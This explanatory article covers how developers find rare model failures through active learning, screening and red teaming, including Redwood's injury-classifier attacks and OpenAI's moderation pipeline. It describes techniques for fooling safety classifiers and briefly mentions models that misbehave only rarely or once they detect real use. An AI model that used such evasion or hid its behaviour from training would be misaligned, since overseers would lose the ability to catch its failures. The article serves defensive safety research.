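# Choosing training inputs that expose model failures: targeted generation and data filtering

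## Why does the choice of training inputs matter?

Developers correct a machine-learning model by training it on inputs for which someone has marked the right output. This corrects only the kinds of failure that those inputs expose, and a model's worst failures may appear once in many thousands of ordinary uses, or only in circumstances that nobody thought to try. To find such failures before users do, developers can write or synthesise new inputs intended to make a particular model fail, which is targeted generation, or search data they have already collected for the inputs most likely to show a failure, which is one meaning of data filtering. A failure is any output that breaks the developer's stated requirement, regardless of its severity, which is how much harm it would do in use.

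### From a label to a correction

A model learns almost nothing from inputs it already handles well. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, is being trained to flag threatening messages. For each message it computes a number q between 0 and 1, which its developers read as the probability that the message is a threat. A person labels the same message, and the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. For a message labelled as a threat, the usual loss is −ln q, which is about 0.05 when q is 0.95 and about 3 when q is 0.05. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) moved slightly, and it shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the model's score is proportional to 1 − q, so a threat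 scored at 0.05 pushes nineteen times as hard as one scored at 0.95.

For models that write text, the label may be a better answer or a human rating instead of a class, but it still applies to the model's output on one particular input.

An input that never enters training contributes no loss, so nothing directly pushes the model away from failing on it. The model may still improve on that input, because all inputs run through the same parameters and training on one threat usually helps with similar threats. Machine learning depends on this spillover, but developers cannot count on it when the training set contains nothing similar to the failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls such failures "uncorrected by default". Some occur on out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble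 those of ordinary use or training, because the world has changed or an adversary is choosing the inputs. Others occur on ordinary, in-distribution inputs but are too rare to have come up.

### When one failure is too many

How much the choice of training inputs matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on whatever inputs arise, without anticipating difficult ones. The model does badly for a while when the inputs change, until retraining catches up. Christiano states the aim as a bound: over T decisions, the total shortfall against a well-behaved model should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the most harm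 one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before the model can learn from what has happened. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. The standard proof covers only convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so Christiano argues by analogy for them. The bound is useless when ρk is large compared with everything at stake, as it would be for a model that could do irreparable damage before anyone retrained it.

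Ziegler and colleagues set out that other case, the high-stakes setting, formally. It has these ingredients:

- a model π, which takes an input x and returns an output y, possibly with some randomness;
- a catastrophe predicate c(x, y), which is true when the output is one that must never occur in use;
- a measure of average performance, R(π) = E[r(x, π(x))], the expected value of a score r over inputs drawn from ordinary use.

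Overseers can evaluate c on any example during training, but doing so on every use would be too slow or too expensive. If they could check c each time, they would block bad outputs as they appeared and worry much less about training inputs. The goal is to modify the model so that it causes far fewer catastrophes, in-distribution and out-of-distribution, while R stays nearly as high as before. The goal includes R because a model that refuses every request never causes a catastrophe. Ziegler and colleagues keep c separate from r, rather than giving catastrophes a hugely negative score in r, so that ordinary training can deal with r and methods built for rare failures can deal with a simpler yes-or-no question.

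Average-case and worst-case aims can then differ greatly. Suppose r is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, and the model fails on 1 input in 10,000. R is 0.9999. Eliminating the failures would raise R by only 0.0001, which most evaluations could not distinguish from noise. But at ten million requests a day, the model fails a thousand times a day. A developer can accept a thousand clumsy sentences, but not a thousand sets of working instructions for a poison, even though R is the same in both cases.

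### The arithmetic of random sampling

The obvious way to look for failures is to draw inputs at random from ordinary use, run the model on them and have people label the outputs. Let p be the base rate, the share of inputs in ordinary use that lead to a given failure. One random input misses the failure with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that chance 95%:

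(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 29,956 labelled inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With only 10,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. At a base rate of 1 in a million, it takes about three million labelled inputs.

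The 30,000 labels contain three failures on average, which is very little to train on. A training set with a thousand failures would take about ten million labels. Labelling mistakes add to the problem. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless output in a hundred as a failure, the 30,000 labels include about 300 false alarms, and someone has to pick out the three real failures.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. Ziegler and colleagues built a system to continue stories without injuring anyone in them. On about 100,000 labelled test examples, their best classifier missed two injuries and their worst missed three. They think plain random sampling is most likely the only unbiased way to estimate a failure rate, so it remains useful for measurement even where it is useless as a source of training inputs.

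Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution. A language model can answer the same query differently on different tries, so each query has its own probability of producing a given bad output, and one good answer doesn't show that the query is safe. Jones and colleagues found that the largest such probabilities in a test grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. A developer can learn from such a forecast that a failure is coming, but fixing it still requires inputs that produce it, and those remain hard to obtain. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for drawing realistic examples of a chosen unwanted behaviour from a language model. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour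 has appeared often enough (the wait described by the formula above) and then trains the model further on those samples so that it produces more of them.

### Other sources of inputs, and two meanings of "filtering"

Screening starts from a pool, a large set of collected, unlabelled inputs such as logged user prompts. A quick test picks out the inputs likely to show a failure, and people label only those. Ziegler and colleagues wrote some of their tests by hand. One selected text that contained the word "sliced" and a weapon word such as "sword", but no food word such as "bread". Developers can also use the current model's outputs to choose which inputs people label next. This is called active learning, and its best-known form, uncertainty sampling, picks the inputs for which the model's answer is least certain.

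Screening a pool of inputs can reduce the number of labels needed to find failures. Suppose a screen keeps 1% of the pool, and that this 1% contains half of the pool's failures. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate among the inputs it keeps is 1 in 200, so labeling about 600 of them finds as many failures, on average, as labeling 30,000 unscreened inputs. The pool must hold 60,000 inputs for this, but most of them don't need labels. However, labeling more of the screened set can't find the other half of the failures, which the screen probably missed because they don't look like the failures its designers had in mind.

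In targeted generation, a person or a program writes an input meant to make a particular model fail, so finding failures does not depend on their base rate. This method may find in minutes a failure that ordinary use would produce once a year. Someone still has to confirm that the result is a failure, and the input may be unlike anything a user would send.

Developers also filter training sets to remove examples they judge too easy, biased or harmful. This adds no inputs or labels, and changes what the model learns only by taking examples away. It is called "data filtering" too, though it is close to the opposite of screening. For example, a team building an injury detector might run a program that scores texts for violence and keep the highest-scoring ones, because that is where injuries appear. A team preparing data for a children's story-writer might use the same program to discard the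 highest-scoring texts. If the story-writing team later wants to teach its model how to respond to a violent prompt, it will need some of the inputs it deleted. Ziegler and colleagues also use "filtering" to mean blocking a model's outputs while it runs, which doesn't involve choosing training data.

### From altered pixels to any input at all

Adversarial training means repeatedly finding inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Early work focused on image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that optimisation could find small changes to an image's pixels that make a classifier get it wrong, as *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) recounts. The attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. An altered photograph of a bird is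 therefore still a photograph of a bird and keeps its original label, so the cycle of attack and retraining can run without human involvement.

Small changes to an image are only one of many ways to make a model fail. Brown and colleagues note that ordinary rotations and shifts, or plain guess-and-check, can also produce errors, and that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations. Models also often report high confidence in blatant errors, so acting only on confident answers does not solve the problem. Brown and colleagues therefore designed a contest with no limit on how far an attack could stray from existing images. Defenders would submit a model that labels pictures as birds or bicycles and may abstain. Attackers, with full access to the model, would break it by finding any picture that all the human judges saw as one and the model confidently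 labelled as the other. To enter, a model had to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so defenders could not win by abstaining too often. To take the main prize, it had to stay unbroken for 90 days.

Because attackers had this freedom, the organisers could no longer label attacks automatically. Human judges had to look at every attack, so the rules capped each team at ten a day. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also covered such attacks, on the grounds that real attackers need not keep their changes imperceptible.

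Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, had meanwhile reached the idea by a different route. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. He assumed an overseer who can recognise a catastrophe during training but has no time to check proposed actions in use. The overseer marks an episode as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations; otherwise an adversary could succeed by inventing a world in which no decision would have helped. With unlimited checks, the solution is to search every possible environment, add any catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds none. This process provably ends if the learner is competent, but the search is exponentially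 large. Christiano's practical substitute was a second model that acts as the environment and earns a reward for each catastrophe it provokes. If it fails N times in a row, the hope is that the system won't cause a catastrophe in the real world either. He saw serious problems with this approach and did not expect it to work on its own.

Alignment researchers were drawn to the method because they worried about models that look fine in training. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, describes a system that performs well on the training distribution but still behaves unacceptably on some input in use. Ziegler and colleagues note that a system whose aims conflict with its developers' aims could do this deliberately, by misbehaving too rarely for training to catch or by waiting for signs that it is in real use. Alignment work also requires far higher reliability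 than academic work on images. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that typical robustness on a standard image benchmark might be 50%, whereas his group wanted as many nines of reliability as it could get on ordinary inputs. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds a more mundane reason. Many alignment proposals have one model give feedback to another, and if the judging model has a weakness, training can reward the other model for exploiting it.

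Adversarial training in this form requires a concrete failing input, which sometimes nobody can produce. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input (a code computed from the input that nobody knows how to reverse) starts with 80 zero bits. The number is too extreme to take literally, since random inputs would trigger the failure about once in 10^24 tries. But a person who discovered such a rule by inspecting the model's parameters would know that the model was unacceptable, but have no example to train it on. "Relaxed" adversarial training would let the adversary submit more general evidence of a failure instead of an input.

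## How are likely failures found in data already collected?

A company that runs a chatbot logs millions of prompts, but can pay people to label perhaps a few thousand at a time. To choose which ones, it can compute an acquisition score a(x) for every input x in the pool and send the highest-scoring inputs to the labellers. In active learning, the company then retrains the model on the new labels, recomputes every score with the retrained model, and selects again. The common formulas for a(x) select different inputs, and each tends to miss a particular kind of failure.

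### Scores for ranking a pool

The simplest formula ranks inputs by predicted probability of failure. A classifier estimates q(x), the probability that x leads to a failure, and the developer sets

a(x) = q(x)

Ranking inputs by the classifier's score finds failures like those it already recognises and misses those that look different. The top of the ranking can also fill up with near-copies of a single prompt. A confirmed failure at q = 0.95 is useful for correcting a chatbot, but it teaches the classifier almost nothing, since the classifier's loss on it is already about 0.05. The classifier learns more from its false alarms, the harmless inputs that also rank near the top.

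Uncertainty sampling favours inputs near the point where the classifier would change its answer:

a(x) = −|q(x) − 0.5|

With more than two classes there are several versions, which Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, define. If the model gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and it is largest when all classes are equally probable. The margin rule picks inputs with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. The least-confidence rule picks inputs whose most probable class has the lowest probability. With two classes all of these give the same ranking, but with three they can differ. Suppose a model gives one message probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for "threat", "insult" and "harmless", and gives another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The margin rule prefers the first message. Entropy prefers the second (1.09 against 0.69),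 and so does least confidence.

A simple case shows why uncertainty sampling can save so many labels. Suppose messages lie along a line from 0 to 1, with harmless ones on the left, harmful ones on the right and an unknown cut-off between them. Labelling the message in the middle of the uncertain stretch halves that stretch, so ten labels locate the cut-off to within about a thousandth. Random sampling would need about a thousand labels, because most would land far from the cut-off. According to MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error after n labels can in theory shrink like 2^−n under active learning, compared with 1/n under random sampling. Retraining a large model after every label is impractical, so developers select a batch at a time.

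The halving trick relies on a single cut-off. If there is a second group of harmful messages at the far left of the line, among messages the model confidently treats as harmless, the search misses it.

A score near 0.5 may also mean only that the input is ambiguous, in which case people will disagree about it too and a label settles little. Comparing several models helps to tell the two situations apart. If every model returns 0.5, they agree that the case is unclear. If half return 0.95 and half return 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but some of the models must be badly wrong and a label will show which. Expected information gain measures this. For M models with predictions q₁ to q_M and average prediction q̄,

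a(x) = H(q̄) − (1/M) Σ H(q_m)

where H(q) is the entropy of a two-class prediction. In the first case the gain is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. In the second it is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. The developer pays for this by running many models, or many randomly altered copies of one model, on the whole pool. The method also misses shared blind spots: models that learned from the same data may all return 0.02 for the same failure, and the gain is then zero.

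None of these scores stops a batch from being repetitive. The 2,000 most uncertain prompts may be 2,000 versions of one question. Diversity methods convert each input into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that similar inputs lie close together. The developer then groups the inputs into clusters and labels a few from each. Another version repeatedly picks the input farthest from everything chosen so far:

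a(x) = min d(x, s), over all inputs s already chosen

where d is the distance between two embeddings. This sends some labels to regions where the model is confident, so it can reach the pocket that uncertainty sampling ignores. But most regions of ordinary traffic contain no failures at all, and a handful of failures may be too few to form a cluster of their own.

Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, tested uncertainty and diversity scores on small image classifiers, in pools where some classes were scarce. Entropy, margin, least confidence and three diversity-based methods all picked too few examples of the rare classes. Kothawade and colleagues did better by starting from a small set Q of known rare examples, 25 in two of their three image collections, and choosing the batch A that maximised a measure of resemblance to it. One of their best measures was

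Σ_{i in Q} max_{j in A} S_ij + Σ_{j in A} max_{i in Q} S_ij

where S_ij is the similarity between known example i and candidate j. Two inputs count as similar if training on them would push the model's parameters in similar directions. The first sum favours a batch that contains a good match for every known example, and the second favours batches in which every member resembles some known example. Average accuracy on the rare classes was about 10 to 18% higher than with the standard scores. "Rare" was generous, though. In one of the pools, the scarce classes made up about one image in eleven. And a developer can only search this way for failures that resemble ones already in hand.

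For rarer targets, *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) combines clustering with a bandit algorithm to choose which advertisements to label. The algorithm first samples a few ads from every cluster, then samples more often from clusters that have yielded confirmed trafficking ads.

All of these formulas treat mild and disastrous failures alike unless the developer adds a weight for severity. Zhi and colleagues warn that anyone who can slip inputs into the pool can design poisoned ones that the selection rule will rank highly.

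### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

In 2022, OpenAI combined several of these scores to train the classifier behind its moderation service, a small GPT-type model that scores text in eight categories of undesired content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the work and reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At the second rate, OpenAI would need to label about 17,600 random prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hateful threat.

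Public datasets could not fill the gap, because OpenAI's traffic consisted of much longer texts and the public labels followed different definitions. The team therefore ran this cycle on production data:

1. Draw a large random set of texts from production, mask personal information, and score every text in every category with the latest model.
2. Select texts by three routes in parallel. One takes texts at random. Another takes texts at random from those that score above a threshold in some category. The last takes texts with scores closest to 0.5.
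3. Merge the selections and re-weight them for diversity using metadata attached to each text, with a weight proportional to the square root of the sample count. On the natural reading, a group with a hundred times as many texts gets only ten times the weight.
4. Have people label the result, add it to the training set, retrain, and begin again.

The team changed the mix of routes as traffic and the categories needing the most work changed. It did not try clustering because that required too much computation. The pipeline searches for undesired text, not directly for the classifier's mistakes, but the two searches overlap when a category has so few examples that the classifier has hardly learned it.

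To test the cycle, Markov and colleagues ran it against plain random sampling. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts, the selection method under test chose about 2,000 of them, people labelled those, and the team trained a new model on everything collected so far. About 40% of the texts that active learning selected were undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones. The gains by category ranged from 10 to 22 times:

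| Category | Share of random texts | Share of actively selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

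These ratios describe what reached the labellers and don't directly measure how good the resulting classifier was. The team measured that with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on about 5,500 production texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the classifier flags. AUPRC runs from 0 to 1 and suits rare classes because a classifier gets no credit for recognising the many harmless texts. Active learning improved AUPRC more than random sampling did in every category.

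The experiment compared the whole strategy with random sampling, so it cannot show how much each route contributed. Even a large improvement over random sampling can yield few examples. Over three rounds, 6,000 randomly selected samples would contain about two hateful threats, and 6,000 actively selected samples would contain about forty. Some subcategories still had very little undesired text after several rounds, so the team used synthetic examples for those. The team also compared public, synthetic and production data as training material.

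### Confident errors

A successful screen can still miss many failures. In an invented example, a pool of 1,000,000 prompts contains 100 that lead to a failure. A screen flags 2,000 prompts, and the people who label them find 60 of the 100. The failure rate is 3% among flagged prompts and 0.01% in the pool, a 300-fold enrichment that is far above anything in OpenAI's experiment, but the other 40 prompts that lead to a failure are not found.

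The other 40 failures are among the 998,000 unflagged prompts, or about 1 in 25,000. A random audit of 2,000 unflagged prompts would find 0.08 failures on average, so about 12 in 13 such audits would find none. The developer would need to label about 75,000 randomly chosen unflagged prompts to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

Many of the 40 may be confident errors, inputs on which the model is wrong but gives a score close to 0 or 1. A failure at q = 0.02 is far below any practical threshold and far from 0.5, so neither the above-threshold route nor the uncertainty route will send it to a labeller. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would not help much if several hundred thousand harmless prompts score about the same. Without a label, the failure contributes no loss, and the retrained model will probably score it at 0.02 again. Further rounds of selection teach the model more about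 prompts like the 60 it found.

A developer can't detect this from the labels alone. Measuring recall only on the 2,000 flagged prompts will give 100%, because the screen flagged every known failure, but recall on the whole pool is 60%.

Harmless text that a classifier confidently scores as harmful is easier to catch than harmful text that it confidently scores as harmless. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier, for example, scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Because such text scores above the threshold, a person may see it and correct the label. The pipeline has no such route for harmful text with a low score. Markov and colleagues found that their model performed poorly on misspellings and on words with spaces between the letters, so harmful text written in these ways may get a low score.

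Their checks on the labellers had a similar gap. Auditing randomly chosen labels was inefficient because nearly all the texts were harmless, and labellers and auditors rarely disagreed about those. In each category, the auditors instead re-examined ten texts that labellers had marked undesired and ten that the model gave a more than 50% chance of being undesired. This worked much better for rare categories, but it could not catch a harmful text that both the labeller and the model had passed as safe.

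OpenAI's pipeline addresses this by including a random slice of prompts, chosen regardless of their scores. If a kind of failure occurs once in 500 prompts, about four examples will turn up in 2,000 randomly chosen ones, even if the screen misses that kind completely. The slice also keeps ordinary harmless text in the training set, because a model trained on a lopsided set learns the wrong patterns. In OpenAI's data, 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were undesired, which may be why the model came to flag the phrase alone as hate.

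But an audit of 2,000 unflagged prompts is unlikely to find failures that occur once in 25,000, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate among unflagged prompts were 0.15%, the audit would still find no failures about one time in twenty. A clean result therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% standard, about 1,500 failures among the unflagged prompts, even though the example has only 40.

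### From 100,000 labels to a few hundred

Since 2022, developers have been able to start the search with much better models. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method that Google uses to find ads that break its policies. It starts with a large language model and a written description of the violation, such as clickbait, instead of a classifier built from earlier labels. Fewer than 1% of ads in production traffic are clickbait.

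A language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, with many mistakes. A program clusters the two groups separately and looks for overlaps between clickbait and benign clusters, since that is where the model seems to be confusing them. Within each overlap, it finds the closest pairs of ads with opposite labels and sends them to policy experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it prioritizes those that cover more of the space. The selection is a form of uncertainty sampling with diversity added. The expert-labeled ads are split at random between a test set and a training set, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

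Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, around 95% of them benign. They tested two small Gemini models on two tasks and measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples in place of the crowdsourced labels, the larger model (3.25 billion parameters) improved from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. The smaller model (1.8 billion parameters) hardly changed, scoring 0.24 against 0.25 on the easier task and 0.13 either way on the harder one, but it needed only a few hundred labels to match the old result. The ten-thousandfold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no comparable figures.

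It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from choosing better inputs, because the labellers changed too. The experts agreed with one another at kappas of about 0.8, while the crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. Training a model on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have separated the two effects, but nobody did this. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform the crowdsourced data reliably.

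The test set came from the same selection process as the training set, so it consists of confusable pairs near the boundary. Scores may therefore be worse than they would be on ordinary ads, but the test set also leaves out confident errors. For example, if the language model places a new style of clickbait deep inside a benign cluster, those ads won't be selected for either set.

Small teams can use a simpler version. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They wanted to sort the attacks by technique, but several techniques were too rare for random labelling to be efficient. For each technique, they labelled a few random prompts, trained a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings, and then repeatedly labelled the prompt closest to the classifier's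 decision boundary. This took only 100 to 200 labels per technique. When random sampling found too few examples to start from, they sometimes searched for prompts similar to a chosen text.

Pfister and colleagues also limited repetition before scoring. They drew 1,000 prompts from each of 18 versions of the game, and in most levels allowed no more than two prompts from the same player. Later, the tool mostly selected edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English with another language. Uncertainty sampling should do this, but they report no comparison with labeling randomly chosen prompts, so a reduction in labeling work is plausible but was not measured.

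### Training on what the screen finds

A good screen produces a collection with far more failures than real traffic contains, which is often what developers want. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the 34,946 training examples were harmful, and plain fine-tuning worked poorly. A classifier that called everything harmless would have been 96.4% accurate. The researchers tried several remedies, including weighting the loss more heavily on harmful examples, and repeating harmful examples or dropping harmless ones until 20% of the set was harmful. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model that checks other models' inputs and outputs. The model's training set of 811,897 examples is 39% unsafe and 5.5% borderline, sampled across nine types of risk to keep common types from crowding out rare ones.

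Rebalancing changes what the scores mean. Suppose a classifier learns from a set that is 40% failures and then gives a new prompt a score of 0.5. If failures really occur once in 10,000 prompts, the actual odds are

(0.5 / 0.5) × (1 / 9,999) ÷ (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700. The prompt that looks most uncertain is almost certainly harmless, and a developer who labels prompts near 0.5 will see hardly any failures. The correction assumes that the failures and the harmless prompts in training resemble those in traffic in everything but their proportions. Selected data usually break that assumption, so the safer course is to set thresholds on a labelled sample of real traffic.

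### Language models as screeners

A language model can read a policy and apply it to an input without task-specific training, but running one over an entire pool takes a lot of compute. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) reduced this by filtering and de-duplicating ads with rules that need little compute, clustering the rest, and asking a language model to review one ad from each cluster. The system then copied the verdict to the other ads in the cluster, so misjudging one ad could wrongly clear them all.

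More recent work uses language models to find new kinds of failure for which no labelled collection exists yet. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, retrieve relevant examples and put them in the model's prompt, so that the system can enforce a rule against a new kind of violation within days and without retraining. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2025) describes a program that compares each image ad with descriptions of forbidden images, written by people and a language model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, also divide the work between people and a language model when training chatbots on human preferences. The language model does the first pass, and people annotate only selected cases.

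Even a better screener misses some failures, and a second screener may catch them. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reported that specialists ran Google's Gemma language model over 188,000 ads and found thousands of problem ads that had already passed Google's own moderation. By contrast, a random audit of ads that have passed moderation may find almost none.

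Two screens can also give a rough estimate of how many failures remain. In the million-prompt example, a second screen might catch 50 failures, including 30 of the 60 that the first screen caught. If the screens miss failures independently, the second has caught about half of all the failures, which puts the total at 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. But language models learn from much the same text and may well miss the same failures. If the true total were 100 but the overlap were 45, the estimate would fall to about 67. The two screens together would have found 65 failures, so the developer would believe that they had found nearly all of them when 35 were still in the pool.

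## How are inputs written or generated to make a model fail?

Screening can only find failure-causing inputs that are already in the pool. In targeted generation, a person or program writes inputs and uses the model's responses to improve them. Developers often call this red teaming. An input written to cause a failure is called an attack, and the model being attacked is called the target.

### The generation loop

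Most methods go through the same steps:

1. Propose an input.
2. Run the target on it.
3. Check whether the output really is a failure.
4. If it is, keep the input, along with the right label or a better answer.
5. Retrain the target on the collection, often mixed with ordinary data.
6. Start again with the retrained target.

A developer who stops at step 4 has a test set. Retraining the model once probably fixes the failures found so far, but the developer has to attack the retrained model to learn whether others remain.

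Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a program that searches for inputs with a high score from a safety classifier will find inputs that fool the classifier as readily as inputs that make the target fail. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) measured this on LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model. The program wrote prompts of six tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It gave each position an adjustable probability for every token in the vocabulary, ran the resulting mix of tokens through the target, and passed the response to a classifier. It then calculated how to shift the probabilities so that the classifier would rate the response as less safe.

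The classifier used in the search marked the responses to 71% of the resulting prompts as unsafe, but a larger, separate classifier marked only 33%. One cause of the gap was that the search classifier received the prompt as well as the response, and sometimes marked a harmless response as unsafe because the prompt was. When Wichers and colleagues removed the prompt from its input during the search, the separate classifier's figure rose to 42%. Penalising unlikely sequences of words helped much more, raising the figures to 94% for the search classifier and 86% for the separate one.

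### The Redwood experiment

The simplest method is for a person to type an input, see the model's response, edit the input and try again. In 2022, Redwood Research tried this and two other ways of producing attacks in a story-writing task.

Ziegler and colleagues studied a system that receives three sentences of fan fiction and must add a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. They counted any new injury to a person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. One language model proposes a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the probability that the sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the classifier blocks the sentence and the first model generates another. The attacks targeted the classifier, and a failure was an injury that it let through.

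The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and its completion, and then collected attacks in three rounds.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05. Partway through, the team replaced the classifier with one trained on some of the attacks collected so far, to push the contractors towards new ideas.

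In the second round, the team gave GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, several examples of paraphrasing and had it paraphrase the human attacks. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier already flagged and kept generating until five to ten remained for each original.

In the third round, contractors had two editing tools. One highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. The other listed plausible replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The program could find edits that fooled the classifier, but it couldn't check whether the text still described the injury, so the contractors did that.

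Labellers then checked all of the snippets:

| Source | Training snippets | Share labelled injurious | Injurious snippets (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story data | 166,210 | 10% | 16,600 |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

Fewer than half of the manual attacks passed the check, although their writers thought they contained injuries. Almost four in five paraphrases failed it. The rejected snippets were still used for training, labelled as harmless.

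To measure what each round contributed, the team trained four classifiers. The first used the story data alone, and each of the other three added the next kind of attack. The team kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by removing a random story snippet for each attack it added, so an improvement could not come from having more data. In the last set, attacks made up about 11% of the snippets.

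The team made the blocking threshold as strict as it could without noticeably worsening the stories, and ended up near 0.002. At that threshold, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. This does little harm when the generator can just write another sentence, but it would be impractical in many applications. The finished system would also have blocked some snippets that counted as successful attacks during data collection, such as one scoring 0.03.

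### What adversarial training changed

Against the baseline classifier, contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a successful attack without the tools and 13 minutes with them. Against the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack, they took 44 minutes and 26 minutes. Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time needed to find a successful attack, with or without the tools, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes).

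The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. Retraining had left old weaknesses in place, though it had apparently not created many new ones.

Training on attacks did no obvious damage to performance on ordinary (in-distribution) stories. In the test of about 100,000 random snippets, each classifier missed two or three injuries, a failure rate of 0.002% to 0.003%. These counts are too small for the test to have detected even a halving of the true rate.

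Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the successful attacks had become milder. One researcher rated how blatant the injury was in ten snippets per classifier, without knowing which classifier each snippet had beaten. The snippets that beat later classifiers got somewhat lower ratings. This could mean only mild failures remained, or that contractors were no longer finding the severe ones. Researchers on the team used the same tools with different tactics and found much more explicit injuries, which supports the second explanation.

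### Redwood's reassessment

Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of its first announcement "too positive". The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and it had fallen well short. After the paper came out, one researcher needed about 40 minutes with the tools to write a completion that plainly described a sudden, violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

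Redwood Research traced part of the problem to its instructions. It had asked contractors to make the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The easy way to do that was to only hint at the injury, and many attacks did. The training data therefore contained many borderline cases but few of the blatant failures that mattered most. Paying contractors for severity might have produced a more useful training set from the same hours of work.

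Redwood Research also updated the target classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, so contractors who found a trick that worked could keep using it, and many did. Retraining after each of many small batches would have made old tricks stop working. Redwood also suspected that some of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of its attackers' writing.

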